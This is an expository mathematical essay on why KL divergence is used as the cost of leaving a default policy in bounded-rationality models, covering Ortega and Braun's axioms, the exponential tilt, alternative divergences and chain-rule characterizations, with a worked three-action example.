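# Why KL divergence is used as the cost of leaving a default policy: the axiomatic arguments and the alternatives

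## What does it mean to charge for leaving a default policy?

Bounded rationality is the study of how people, animals and machines make decisions with limited time, information and computing power. Expected utility theory, the classical theory of choice, ignores these limits and assumes that a decision-maker knows the utility of every option, or can work it out without effort, and takes the best one. One family of models accounts for the limits by adding a cost for leaving a default policy, which is the set of probabilities with which the decision-maker would act before deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities, and the cost rises the further they move from the default. Most of these models measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced into statistics in 1951. Other measures lead to different behaviour, so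 several authors have looked for axioms that imply KL.

### The objective and the reasons for it

Take a finite set of actions. The default policy q gives each action x a probability q(x), the utility function gives it a number U(x), and the decision-maker picks a new policy p. It picks the p that maximises

expected utility of p − α × (cost of moving from q to p).

The number α is the temperature, a word from physics. It is the price, in utility, of one unit of cost.

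The running example has three actions, A, B and C, with default probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and utilities 0, 1 and 2. Following the default policy yields an expected utility of 0.7. If leaving the default has no cost, the best policy is to choose C every time, which yields 2. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so without a cost some single action always does at least as well as any mixture.

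The cost of leaving a default policy can represent limited time to search, limited information flow, or caution. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that must pick a direction of flight and would be eaten before it could compare every path. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses a pile of straws. Anyone can find the longest of ten, but in a huge disordered heap it makes more sense to draw straws at random until one is long enough. The default then stands for what the decision-maker already knows about where good options lie. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes the cost as a possible limit on how much information can reach whatever carries out the action. In machine learning the motive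 is often caution. Developers who adjust a language model after its initial training reward it for good outputs and penalise it for drifting from a reference version, which serves as q.

Subtracting a deliberation cost from utility leads to a regress, as Ortega and colleagues point out. Working out the best balance between utility and cost also takes deliberation, so it needs its own cost term, and so on without end. They avoid this by attributing the trade-off to an outside observer. The decision-maker only tries to maximise U, but it runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee and commits to whatever it has. To the observer, it appears to be deliberately maximising utility minus a cost. This stops the regress, but interruption alone does not determine which cost function the observer would infer.

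The choice of cost function affects what the decision-maker does. Suppose any departure from q, however slight, had the same fixed cost. In the example, the most the decision-maker could gain by moving is 1.3, so it would stay at the default if the cost exceeded 1.3 and otherwise move entirely to C. A cost that grows smoothly with the size of the move leads to a policy between these two, and the way it grows determines how much probability B keeps and whether A keeps any. Gottwald and Braun first write the objective with an unspecified cost, and they call the choice of that cost the critical point of the whole framework.

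### KL divergence

The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the actions and the logarithm is natural, so that the unit is the nat. For each action the logarithm is positive if deliberation raised its probability and negative if deliberation lowered it. KL averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. Actions with p(x) = 0 contribute nothing. If p gives weight to an action that q rules out, KL is infinite, so a zero in the default is a ban that no utility can lift. Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, gives the standard reading from information theory: KL measures the waste when someone encodes a language with letter frequencies p using a code designed for frequencies q.

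KL is zero only when the policy has not moved at all. The proof needs one inequality, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(x)/p(x) for every action that p uses. Then

The charge for leaving a default policy q for another policy p, KL(p‖q), is never negative. Because log x ≤ x − 1, summing over the actions p uses gives −KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − 1 ≤ 0. The last step holds because Σ q, the total default probability of those actions, is at most 1.

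So KL is never negative. It is zero only if q and p give the same probability to every action that p uses. Those probabilities already add up to 1, so q gives the other actions zero probability.

KL divergence is not symmetric, because KL(p‖q) averages under p and KL(q‖p) averages under q. If the default q chooses C with probability 1/5 and p chooses it every time, KL(p‖q) is log 5, or 1.609 nats. KL(q‖p) is infinite, because q still uses A and B. The decision-maker's penalty is KL(p‖q), so dropping an action altogether incurs only a finite penalty.

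### The exponential tilt

With KL as the cost, the objective becomes what physicists would recognise as a (negative) free energy difference:

Σ p(x) U(x) − α Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

The only constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1, and one Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of it. Add λ(Σ p(x) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to a single p(x) to zero:

U(x) − α [ log( p(x)/q(x) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.

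Solving for the logarithm gives

log p(x) = log q(x) + U(x)/α + (λ − α)/α.

The last term is the same for every action, so it does no more than scale the probabilities until they sum to 1. Exponentiating,

p(x) = q(x) exp( U(x)/α ) / Z, with Z = Σ q(x) exp( U(x)/α ).

This is the exponential tilt. It is positive wherever q is positive, so the derivation did not need to impose p(x) ≥ 0. It is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same steps for a language model, with the model's outputs as actions and a reward as utility.

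In the example at α = 1, the weights before scaling are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 for B and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478 for C. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives p = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Expected utility rises from 0.7 to 1.350, and subtracting the KL divergence of 0.323 leaves 1.027. The odds of C against A rise from 0.4 to 0.4 × e² = 2.96, and B does not affect this change.

There is also a route without calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the tilt and the maximum together from the fact that KL is never negative. Take any policy r at all. Since log p = log q + U/α − log Z, substituting into the definition of KL(r‖p) and multiplying by α gives

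α log Z − [ expected utility of r − α KL(r‖q) ] = α KL(r‖p).

The left side is how far r's score falls below α log Z. The right side is zero when r is the tilt and positive otherwise, so α log Z is the highest attainable score and only the tilt attains it. In the example, the default scores 0.7, which is 0.327 below the maximum, and KL(q‖p) is also 0.327. Choosing C every time scores 2 − 1.609 = 0.391, which is worse than following the default without deliberating.

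The identity is useful when the decision-maker cannot reach every policy, for example because a neural network can represent only some of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the objective over the reachable policies amounts to finding the one with the smallest KL divergence to the tilt. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) applies the identity to language models in this way.

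Researchers have found the formula many times. Dymetman traces it through Kappen's 2005 and Todorov's 2007 work on control and Ziebart's 2010 work on reinforcement learning, and finds that much of the later literature on language models rediscovered it independently. Gottwald and Braun also list game theory and the economics of limited attention among the fields that use KL costs. This wide use is weak evidence that KL is the correct cost, because a closed-form solution is a good reason to adopt a model whether or not it is accurate.

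### What the temperature does

| α | p(A), p(B), p(C) | Expected utility | KL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.412, 0.317, 0.271 | 0.860 | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.25 | 0.001, 0.027, 0.972 | 1.972 | 1.468 | 1.605 |
| towards 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 2.000 |

The value in the last column is α log Σ q(x) exp(U(x)/α), expected utility less the charge. When α is very large, U/α is close to zero for every action, the exponentials are all close to 1, and the policy stays at the default. The value then tends to the default's own expected utility. When α is very small, the term with the largest utility swamps the rest of the sum, the policy concentrates on the best action, and the value tends to the highest utility available. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability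 in the proportions the default gave them. Ortega and colleagues describe the limit as a uniform distribution over the tied actions, but by their own formula that holds only if the default treats those actions equally. (They also use the letter α for the inverse of the temperature, and Ortega and Braun write β for it.)

Ortega and Braun call the value a certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed payment that would be worth exactly as much as facing the decision. The temperature α need not be a literal charge per nat. Gottwald and Braun instead fix an upper limit on KL and choose α so that the policy stays within it. In the example, a limit of 0.323 nats and a charge of 1 per nat lead to the same policy.

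### Other ways to measure the move

For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is Σ q f(p/q), and f(t) = t log t gives KL. Csiszár introduced this family, which Ali and Silvey discovered independently, and surveys it in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008). The Rényi divergence and the Tsallis relative entropy each depend on an order a, a positive number other than 1, and both tend to KL as a tends to 1. The second is named after Tsallis because of a 1988 paper in statistical physics, although, as Leinster notes, Havrda and Charvát had published the underlying entropy in 1967.

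The table prices the same move, from q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to p = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), under each measure.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Σ p log(p/q) | 0.323 |
| f-divergence with f(t) = −log t | KL with p and q exchanged | 0.327 |
| f-divergence with f(t) = half the distance from t to 1 | total variation | 0.329 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | log(Σ p^a q^(1−a)) / (a − 1) | 0.166 |
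| Rényi, order 2 | same formula | 0.558 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | (Σ p^a q^(1−a) − 1) / (a − 1) | 0.159 |
| Tsallis, order 2 | chi-squared divergence | 0.748 |

This p is the best policy only when the cost is KL; under the chi-squared cost, a different policy would be best. Every Tsallis relative entropy of positive order is an f-divergence. The Rényi divergence is not an f-divergence, but it is a function of the Tsallis value of the same order. At order 2, it is log(1 + 0.748) = 0.558. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, which is consistent with its values here of 0.166, 0.323 and 0.558 at orders 1/2, 1 and 2.

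Two properties separate these measures. The first is additivity over independent decisions, which means that the cost of two unrelated decisions, each with its own default, is the sum of the two costs. If the decision-maker faces the example twice independently, KL is 0.646 for the pair, twice the 0.323 for a single decision. Every Rényi divergence is also additive. The chi-squared divergence is not, since it is 2.054 for the pair, well above twice the 0.748 for a single decision.

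The chain rule covers decisions that depend on one another. It requires the cost of a decision to equal the cost of its first stage plus the expected cost, under p, of its second stage. Suppose the decision-maker in the example first decides whether to take A and, if not, chooses between B and C. Under KL, the cost is 0.223 for the first stage and 0.121 for the second, which occurs with probability 0.821. The total is 0.223 + 0.821 × 0.121 = 0.323, the same as for a single-step decision. The Rényi divergence of order 2 violates the chain rule, giving 0.528 for the two stages and 0.558 for the single step. Additivity is the special case in which the second stage is the same whatever happens in the first, so the chain rule is the stronger requirement.

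### What an axiom can fix

An axiom may constrain the numerical cost, the policy the decision-maker ends up with, or the choices an outsider can observe, and each kind of constraint determines something different.

The chain rule is an axiom about the cost itself. Leinster proves that the only costs satisfying it and three mild conditions are constant multiples of KL divergence, and α can absorb the constant. Ortega and Braun also start from the cost when they derive the objective by treating utility as a log-probability. Such axioms determine the cost of each departure from the default policy, provided that the decision-maker's cost satisfies them.

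Csiszár distinguishes axioms of this kind from axioms on the policy, which apply to a rule that takes a default and a set of constraints and returns a distribution. In the example, under one of his axioms, if the only constraint fixes the combined probability of B and C, the rule must split that probability in the default's ratio of 3 to 2. Axioms like this can single out the rule "minimise KL", but they don't determine the cost, because minimising the square of KL returns the same distribution under every constraint. Subtracting the square of KL from expected utility still gives an exponential tilt of the default, but the temperature changes from one decision to the next.

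An observer who knows the default policy q and counts how often the decision-maker takes A, B and C can recover only the utility differences divided by α. Doubling both α and every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but doubles the charge in units of utility.

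## How does treating utility as a log-probability lead to KL?

In *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), Ortega and Braun took a system with no explicit reward signal and looked for rewards that would fit its behaviour. The system could produce many histories, some likelier than others, and an observer may infer that it prefers the likelier ones. This starting point included no default policy or cost of leaving one. In later papers, they gave the system a new goal and compared its situation before and after. This comparison yields the KL divergence.

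### Three axioms and a logarithm

The 2009 paper places three requirements on a reward function on events, where an event is any set of outcomes, such as "A or B". Rewards must be real numbers. They must add up over conjunctions, so the reward of drinking coffee and eating a croissant equals the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. One event must have a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, call these rewards utilities and allow them all to shift by the same constant, because only differences between utilities matter.

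Ortega and Braun (2011) give the tidiest statement of the argument in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. They assign each event a utility U and define the utility gained by narrowing an event F to "E and F" as u(E|F) = U(E and F) − U(F). They require the following for all events E, F, G and H:

1. The gain is a function of the conditional probability: u(E|F) = f(P(E|F)), for some real-valued f.
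2. Gains are additive over conjunctions: u(E and F|G) = u(E|G) + u(F|E and G).
3. Gains rise with probability: u(E|F) > u(G|H) exactly when P(E|F) > P(G|H).

Their theorem is that f(p) = α log p, where α is some positive constant. (A fourth axiom covers an opponent who works against the decision-maker. It reverses the third and makes α negative.)

The theorem needs only the third axiom. The second holds for any U because the gain is a difference, so the gain from G to "E and G" plus the gain from there to "E and F and G" equals the gain from G to "E and F and G". The first follows from the third because, if two conditional probabilities are equal, neither gain can exceed the other. The gains must then be equal, so the gain depends only on the conditional probability. The third axiom is strong because it compares gains between unrelated events. Suppose someone drinks coffee on half of all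 mornings and eats a croissant on half of the coffee mornings. Then going from "a morning" to "a morning with coffee" must change utility by exactly as much as going from there to "a morning with coffee and a croissant".

The proof follows Claude Shannon's 1948 argument for entropy. Take n events, each of which has probability p given all the earlier ones. Their conjunction has probability p^n, and by additivity its gain is the sum of n equal gains, so

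f(p^n) = n f(p).

Setting p = 1 gives f(1) = 0, and since f is increasing it must be negative for every p below 1. Now take two probabilities p and s, both between 0 and 1. For any n there is a whole number m such that

s^(m+1) < p^n ≤ s^m.

Take logarithms and divide by n log s, which is negative and so turns the inequalities round:

m/n ≤ log p / log s < (m+1)/n.

Because f is increasing, it preserves the order of the three powers, and the rule for powers turns them into (m+1) f(s) < n f(p) ≤ m f(s). Dividing by n f(s), which is also negative, gives

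m/n ≤ f(p) / f(s) < (m+1)/n.

So log p / log s and f(p) / f(s) both lie in the same interval of width 1/n. With p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, ten events confine both ratios to the range from 1.7 to 1.8, and a hundred events confine them to the range from 1.73 to 1.74. As n grows the interval shrinks to a point, the ratios must be equal, and f(p)/log p is therefore the same positive number for every p. That number is α. (In 2009 and again in 2010, Ortega and Braun print the first inequality with the two powers of s exchanged, which no s below 1 can satisfy. The argument survives the slip.)

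The proof needs an unlimited supply of events, but a decision-maker with three actions has only finitely many. In the running example, if the utilities of all other events equal the logarithms of their default probabilities, U(B) could lie anywhere from −1.25 to −1.17, instead of at log 0.3 = −1.204, without violating the third axiom. Ortega and Braun assume a dense collection of events in 2009, and in later versions they require one f that works in every probability space. Either way, the axioms must cover far more than the decision in hand. In effect, the decision-maker must be able to attach as many coin tosses to its choice as the proof needs. The 2009 paper also gives impossible events a reward of minus infinity, which isn't a real number, so the axioms can hold only for events of positive probability.

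### Where KL appears

By the theorem, every policy P has a utility function U(x) = α log P(x) + β, where β is the arbitrary constant. Ortega and Braun call P and U conjugate. Equivalently, P(x) is proportional to exp(U(x)/α). With α = 1 and β = 0, the conjugate utilities of A, B and C under the running example's default policy are −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609.

The second half of the derivation needs an objective. In 2010 Ortega and Braun define the free utility of any policy r as its expected utility plus α times its entropy:

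J(r; U) = Σ r(x) U(x) − α Σ r(x) log r(x).

They then prove that the conjugate policy P maximises J. Substituting U = α log P + β turns J into β − α KL(r‖P), which is largest at r = P because KL is never negative and equals zero there.

Now let the decision-maker start at q, whose conjugate utility is α log q + β, and give it a target utility U. Ortega and Braun add the two together. The free utility of a policy r is now

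Σ r(x) [ α log q(x) + β + U(x) ] − α Σ r(x) log r(x)

= Σ r(x) U(x) − α Σ r(x) log( r(x) / q(x) ) + β.

KL enters in the second line, where α log q, the utility of the old policy, combines with −α log r, from the entropy, to form a relative entropy. Subtracting β, the free utility before the target arrived, leaves expected target utility minus α times the KL divergence from the default, which is the free energy objective.

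The KL cost combines two quantities that were not introduced as costs. When the decision-maker in the example moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the expected value of its old conjugate utility falls by 0.297 and its entropy falls by 0.025. Together, up to rounding, these give the KL divergence of 0.323, so most of the cost is the loss in expected utility. The 2011 paper interprets the whole term as the information cost of turning one distribution into another. It supports this interpretation with the work needed to compress a gas in a box, an argument that depends on physics and not on the axioms.

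In the 2009 paper, the KL divergence measures how badly an agent predicts its observations. The agent's expected reward is lower than the reward of the combined agent-environment system by this amount. It was only in 2010 that KL was used as a penalty for leaving a default policy.

### Does frequency show what is desirable?

The third axiom, which ties desirability to frequency, is a postulate. The 2011 paper makes this clear by introducing the results that follow with "If one is willing to accept Definition 1", the definition that contains the axioms.

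Ortega and colleagues defend the link by appeal to revealed preference, Paul Samuelson's 1938 idea that economists can infer preferences from choices. They treat a preference as a tendency to choose one course of action over another, repeated in similar circumstances. They argue that expected utility theory is the exception because it requires exactly the same choice every time. This reasonably supports ranking actions by how often a decision-maker takes them. But the axiom also requires the differences between utilities to be equal whenever the conditional probabilities are equal, and observing which of two actions is more common cannot establish that.

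The result also depends on which frequencies we use. In the running example, the decision-maker takes A half the time before deliberating, so the 2011 axioms make A the most desirable action when applied to those frequencies, even though its target utility is the lowest of the three. Adding the two utilities resolves the conflict arithmetically, but the sum combines a habit with a goal, and the axioms were supposed to be about desirability. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues instead infer preferences from the change that deliberation makes, so an action is desirable if its probability went up relative to the others. In the example, the ratios p/q for A, B and C are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, which gives the order C, B, A and agrees with the target utilities. I think this is the better postulate, but it concerns a pair of policies rather than one.

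Groups of actions raise a different problem. "A or B" is more probable than A, so it has a higher utility (log 0.8 = −0.223, against −0.693 for A and −1.204 for B). In expected utility theory, the value of an uncertain prospect always lies between the values of its best and worst outcomes. Here the value of "A or B" lies above both, because the exponentials of the utilities add, as Ortega and Braun noted in 2009. The event "A, B or C" has the highest utility because it is certain to happen. Coffee with a croissant can also never have a higher utility than coffee, however good the croissant, because having both cannot be more probable than having coffee.

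Ortega and Braun admit that rewards which are never positive might seem unnatural, but reply that the desirabilities of single outcomes can always be shifted and rescaled to fit the log-probability form. At α = 1, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 become −2.408, −1.408 and −0.408, which are the logarithms of probabilities that sum to 1. This resolves the problem for single actions but not for groups of actions.

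The 2015 paper contains a better answer. Ortega and colleagues give a group of actions the value

α log Σ q(y | group) exp( U(y)/α ),

where the sum runs over the actions y in the group and the weights are their default shares of it. For B and C the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the value is 1.523, which does lie between 1 and 2. Splitting an action into several identical versions leaves its value unchanged. This fits the axioms, too. The utility of the event "B or C" is log 0.5 = −0.693 before the target arrives and 0.830 afterwards, and the difference is 1.523. The awkward excess is present in both numbers and cancels. What the log-probability reading describes coherently, then, is a change in utility. As an account of how good an event is in itself, it departs from the ordinary notion.

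### Starting from the cost of an event

Ortega and Braun recast the theory in the language of thermodynamics in 2012, and still presented the axiomatic derivation as their main contribution. Three years later Ortega and colleagues turned the postulate round. Instead of treating probable events as desirable, they treat improbable events as hard to bring about. Their "decision complexity" is the cost of narrowing a set F down to a smaller set E inside it. It must be a continuous function of P(E|F), it must add up when the narrowing happens in stages, and it must fall as P(E|F) rises. The same kind of argument as before gives

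cost of E given F = −α log P(E|F).

The complexity can be pictured as a search in which an agent draws points at random from F until one lands in E. This takes 1/P(E|F) draws on average, so the complexity is α times the logarithm of the expected number of draws. The logarithm comes from the additivity requirement, not from the search. Narrowing the options a hundredfold takes ten times as many draws on average as narrowing them tenfold, but its complexity is only twice as large because it is equivalent to two tenfold steps.

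Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, gives the most compact version. He states the same three requirements, under the names continuity, transitivity and monotonicity, and then treats deliberation itself as an event. Before thinking, the decision-maker is in an event c, within which action x has the default probability q(x). Thinking narrows c to a smaller event d, within which x has probability p(x). By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that d occurs, given c and given that the action is x, is

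P(d | x and c) = P(d|c) p(x) / q(x).

Taking −α log of both sides gives the cost of the narrowing for someone who already knows that the action will be x. It equals the cost of d given c, minus α log(p(x)/q(x)). Average this over the actions using p, rearrange, and the result is Ortega's identity:

cost of d given c = Σ p(x) × (cost of d given x and c) + α KL(p‖q).

He calls the last term the choice tax. (His constant β multiplies the logarithm at the start of the note and divides it later on. Here α multiplies throughout.)

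One such event in the running example comes from rejection sampling, which Ortega and colleagues describe. The decision-maker draws an action x from the default, accepts it with probability exp((U(x) − 2)/α), where 2 is the highest available utility, and draws again if it rejects. Let d be the event that it accepts a given draw. The numbers for α = 1 are below.

| Action | Default q | Chance of acceptance | Cost, −log of that chance | Share of accepted draws, p |
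|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.135 | 2 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.529 |

The last column is the exponential tilt. The overall chance of acceptance is 0.378, so the cost of d is −log 0.378 = 0.973. The expected cost of the separate choices is 0.179 × 2 + 0.292 × 1 = 0.650, and the KL divergence is 0.323. These add up to 0.973, the cost of d. Subtracting 0.973 from the highest utility, 2, gives 1.027, the value of the decision.

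The identity is exact and holds for any event d, but it is less clear that it makes KL(p‖q) an added cost. Averaging the separate costs under the default q instead of p gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, and the identity becomes 0.973 = 1.3 − 0.327. Here 0.327 is the *reverse* divergence, KL(q‖p), and it is subtracted. Both decompositions are correct. One can reasonably argue for averaging under p because a decision-maker bears the cost of the action it ends up taking, but the algebra does not favor either choice.

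The total is also larger than the KL term. Many different events d lead from q to the same p, and the lowest cost among them is α times the largest value of log(p(x)/q(x)). In the example that is log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973, so the sampling procedure already uses the event with the lowest cost. This quantity is the limit of the Rényi divergence as its order goes to infinity. If the cost of moving from q to p is the cost of bringing about d, then the axioms on events lead to that limit and not to KL. Ortega and colleagues instead treat the average as the cost of the choices themselves and the KL term as a penalty for not knowing in advance which choice it will be.

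Ortega's next step is the weak one. To turn the identity into an objective, he replaces the separate choice costs with arbitrary numbers, lets p vary, and minimises. But in the identity, the costs and the policy can't vary separately. Once the costs are 2, 1 and 0 and the default is q, p has to be (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which leaves nothing to minimise. Setting p = q anyway gives 1.3, but an event that leaves the default unchanged must accept all three actions with the same probability, so its costs can't be 2, 1 and 0, and the 1.3 isn't the cost of any such event. Ortega and colleagues take the same step in 2015 and justify it on the grounds that the expression is convex in p. Convexity guarantees a single minimum, which does fall on the right policy, but it gives a decision-maker no reason to compare policies by this expression.

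### Other objectives with the same maximum

The free utility J has the same weakness. Ortega and Braun (2010) show that the conjugate policy P maximises J, which equals β − α KL(r‖P). But P would still be the only maximiser if the KL term were replaced with the chi-squared divergence of r from P, total variation, or any other measure that is zero when r = P and positive otherwise. The result is therefore no argument for KL. Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimises.

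Something does separate the KL version from its rivals, however, and it becomes visible when one writes each objective as expected utility minus a charge. Let p be the tilt for the target utility U. With KL, the charge for a policy r is α KL(r‖q), whatever the utilities are. With chi-squared in its place, the charge is

expected utility of r − α log Z + (chi-squared divergence of r from p).

In the running example, the cost of staying at the default would be 0.700 − 1.027 + 0.781 = 0.453. If all three actions had equal utilities, the tilt would equal the default and this cost would be zero. An amount that changes with the utilities while the policy and the default stay the same isn't a useful measure of the cost of deviation.

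Costs other than KL can also depend only on the policy and the default. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) plots the bounded-rational objective for three actions with KL, Pearson chi-squared and squared Hellinger as the cost, keeping the losses and the prior fixed. As the weight on the loss grows, the best policy moves away from the prior along a different path for each cost. The chi-squared and Hellinger objectives are also well behaved, but unlike the KL objective, their solutions aren't exponential tilts of the prior.

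### If the policy is always the tilt, the cost is KL

Suppose a decision-maker maximises expected utility minus a cost C(p) that does not depend on the utilities, and the default q gives every action positive probability. Suppose also that, for some fixed α, the tilted policy p_U ∝ q exp(U/α) is optimal for every utility function U. Then C(p) = α KL(p‖q) plus a constant for every policy p that gives all actions positive probability. This holds without any assumption about the shape of C, such as continuity or convexity.

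Write V(U) for the best score attainable when the utilities are U:

V(U) = Σ p_U(x) U(x) − C(p_U).

Change the utilities from U to W. The old policy p_U is still available, and its cost is the same as before, because C does not depend on the utilities. Its score is now V(U) + Σ p_U(x) (W(x) − U(x)), and the best score can't be lower than that. Exchanging the roles of U and W gives a bound from the other side, and together they are

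Σ p_U(x) (W(x) − U(x)) ≤ V(W) − V(U) ≤ Σ p_W(x) (W(x) − U(x)).

Suppose W equals U except that the utility of one action x is higher by ε > 0. Then V rises by at least ε p_U(x) and at most ε p_W(x). As ε shrinks, p_W(x) approaches p_U(x), since the tilt varies smoothly with the utilities. So the slope of V with respect to U(x) is p_U(x).

Integrating that slope gives V(U) = α log Z + k, where Z = Σ q(x) exp(U(x)/α) and k is a constant. This follows because the derivative of α log Z with respect to U(x) is q(x) exp(U(x)/α)/Z, which is p_U(x), the same as the slope of V, and two functions with the same slopes everywhere differ by a constant. In the running example, raising the utility of C from 2 to 2.01 raises log Z by 0.0053, which is 0.529 × 0.01.

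It remains to solve for the cost:

C(p_U) = Σ p_U(x) U(x) − α log Z − k.

The formula for the tilt gives U(x) − α log Z = α log(p_U(x)/q(x)). Averaging both sides under p_U gives E_{p_U}[U] − α log Z = α KL(p_U‖q), so C(p_U) = α KL(p_U‖q) − k. Every policy p with no zeros is the tilt for the utility function U(x) = α log(p(x)/q(x)), so the cost formula covers all such policies. If staying at the default costs nothing, k is zero.

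This repairs both derivations. The 2010 version no longer needs the free utility. The theorem on log-probabilities, together with the rule that the target utility adds to the old one, gives a policy proportional to q exp(U/α) for every U, and KL follows if we require a cost that doesn't depend on the utilities. In the 2024 version, accepting each draw with probability exp((U(x) − highest utility)/α) produces the same tilted policy for every U, so the arbitrary numbers are no longer needed. The proof works however the tilt is derived, so an argument from Luce's choice axiom, a condition on observed choice frequencies, would serve equally well. The chain rule theorem doesn't need the tilt because it constrains the cost directly.

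The derivation relies heavily on the rule that utilities add, which Ortega and Braun assume without an axiom of its own. Giving the old utility a weight of 1 in the sum is easy to defend. With any other weight, the policy would be proportional to a power of q times exp(U/α), and a decision-maker with no goal would drift away from its default. But adding the old and new utilities is still an assumption, and so is the constant temperature. If the temperature varies, as it does when the cost is the square of KL, the proof fails at the step where it integrates the slope.

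The theorem only partly determines the cost of policies that rule out an action altogether, because no finite utilities produce them as a tilt of the default. Their cost must be at least α KL(p‖q), or the decision-maker would prefer them for some utility functions, but it could be higher. At α = 1, choosing C every time must cost at least 1.609, and raising that cost to 5 would not change the decision-maker's choices for any utility function.

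## Why does splitting a decision into steps single out KL?

If a decision-maker's optimal policy is always the exponential tilt, its cost must be KL. An older group of theorems derives KL without mentioning utilities or optimal policies, by placing conditions on the cost as a function of a default q and a new policy p. The most important condition is the chain rule, which requires a decision to have the same total cost whether it is made in one step or in stages.

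### One decision, priced twice

Take again the running example, split into A against {B, C} and then B against C. At the first stage the default is (0.5, 0.5) and the new policy is (0.179, 0.821). Between B and C the default is (0.6, 0.4) and the new policy is (0.356, 0.644). The table multiplies the cost of choosing between B and C by 0.821, the probability under p that the decision-maker faces that choice. (The totals come from unrounded figures.)

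| Measure | A or {B, C} | B or C, times 0.821 | Two stages | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.223 | 0.100 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| KL with p and q exchanged | 0.266 | 0.101 | 0.367 | 0.327 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.345 | 0.182 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.159 |
| Chi-squared | 0.412 | 0.204 | 0.617 | 0.748 |

Only KL gives the same total cost whether the decision is made at once or in steps. Splitting the decision lowers the total under chi-squared and raises it under the Tsallis cost of order 1/2.

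The Tsallis costs have their own chain rule. Leinster shows that if a group of actions has probability w under the new policy and v under the default, the cost of choosing within the group is weighted by w^a v^(1−a), where a is the order. For chi-squared, which has order 2, the weight of {B, C} is 0.821²/0.5 = 1.348, and the total is 0.412 + 1.348 × 0.249 = 0.748, the same as for deciding in a single step. So every cost in this family can be computed in steps, but KL is the only one whose weight is w, the probability of reaching the group.

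That weight suits a decision-maker who thinks about B and C only after ruling out A, and who therefore does that thinking 82.1% of the time. It suits a chess player who prepares a reply to every opening before the game less well, because the player does all the preparation, including for openings that never arise. The chain rule is a claim about when deliberation happens and how its costs add up, and a decision-maker could violate it without being irrational.

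### From the chain rule to the logarithm

The classic proof goes back to Arthur Hobson's *A new theorem of information theory* (1969), which adapted Shannon's argument for entropy. It starts with uniform distributions and assumes that costs are never negative, that staying at the default has zero cost, and that relabelling the actions does not change the cost. Let L(N) be the cost of moving from a uniform default over N options to choosing one option with certainty.

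Arrange NK options in N blocks of K. Picking one option is the same as picking a block and then an option inside it, so the chain rule gives

L(NK) = L(N) + L(K).

Now consider narrowing N options to M of them, with equal probability on each of the M. As a first stage, the decision-maker moves all its probability onto the chosen group. The second stage is free, because inside the group the options keep the equal shares that the default gave them. If the decision-maker goes on to pick a single option, it pays L(M) more, and the total must be L(N). Therefore

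cost of narrowing N to M = L(N) − L(M).

Costs are never negative, so L cannot decrease as N grows. Since L also turns products into sums, it must be a multiple of the logarithm. The proof places a power of one integer between successive powers of another, the same argument Ortega and Braun took from Shannon. The cost of narrowing N options to M is therefore c log(N/M) for some constant c.

We can handle unequal probabilities by dividing each outcome into equally likely tickets. For example, suppose the default policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The default is then a uniform draw from 30 tickets, with 15 marked A, 9 marked B and 6 marked C. The new policy is a uniform draw from 10 of those tickets, with 2 marked A, 3 marked B and 5 marked C. With c = 1, narrowing the 30 tickets to 10 costs log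 3 = 1.099.

The same move also happens in two stages. The decision-maker first changes the probabilities of the letters, which is the cost in question, and then narrows the tickets within the letter: 15 to 2 for A, 9 to 3 for B, 6 to 5 for C. Those narrowings cost 2.015, 1.099 and 0.182, and their average under the new policy is 0.824. The chain rule leaves 1.099 − 0.824 = 0.275 for the change of letters, and 0.275 is the KL divergence. In general, with q(x) = n(x)/N and p(x) = m(x)/M,

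log(N/M) − Σ p(x) log( n(x)/m(x) ) = Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ).

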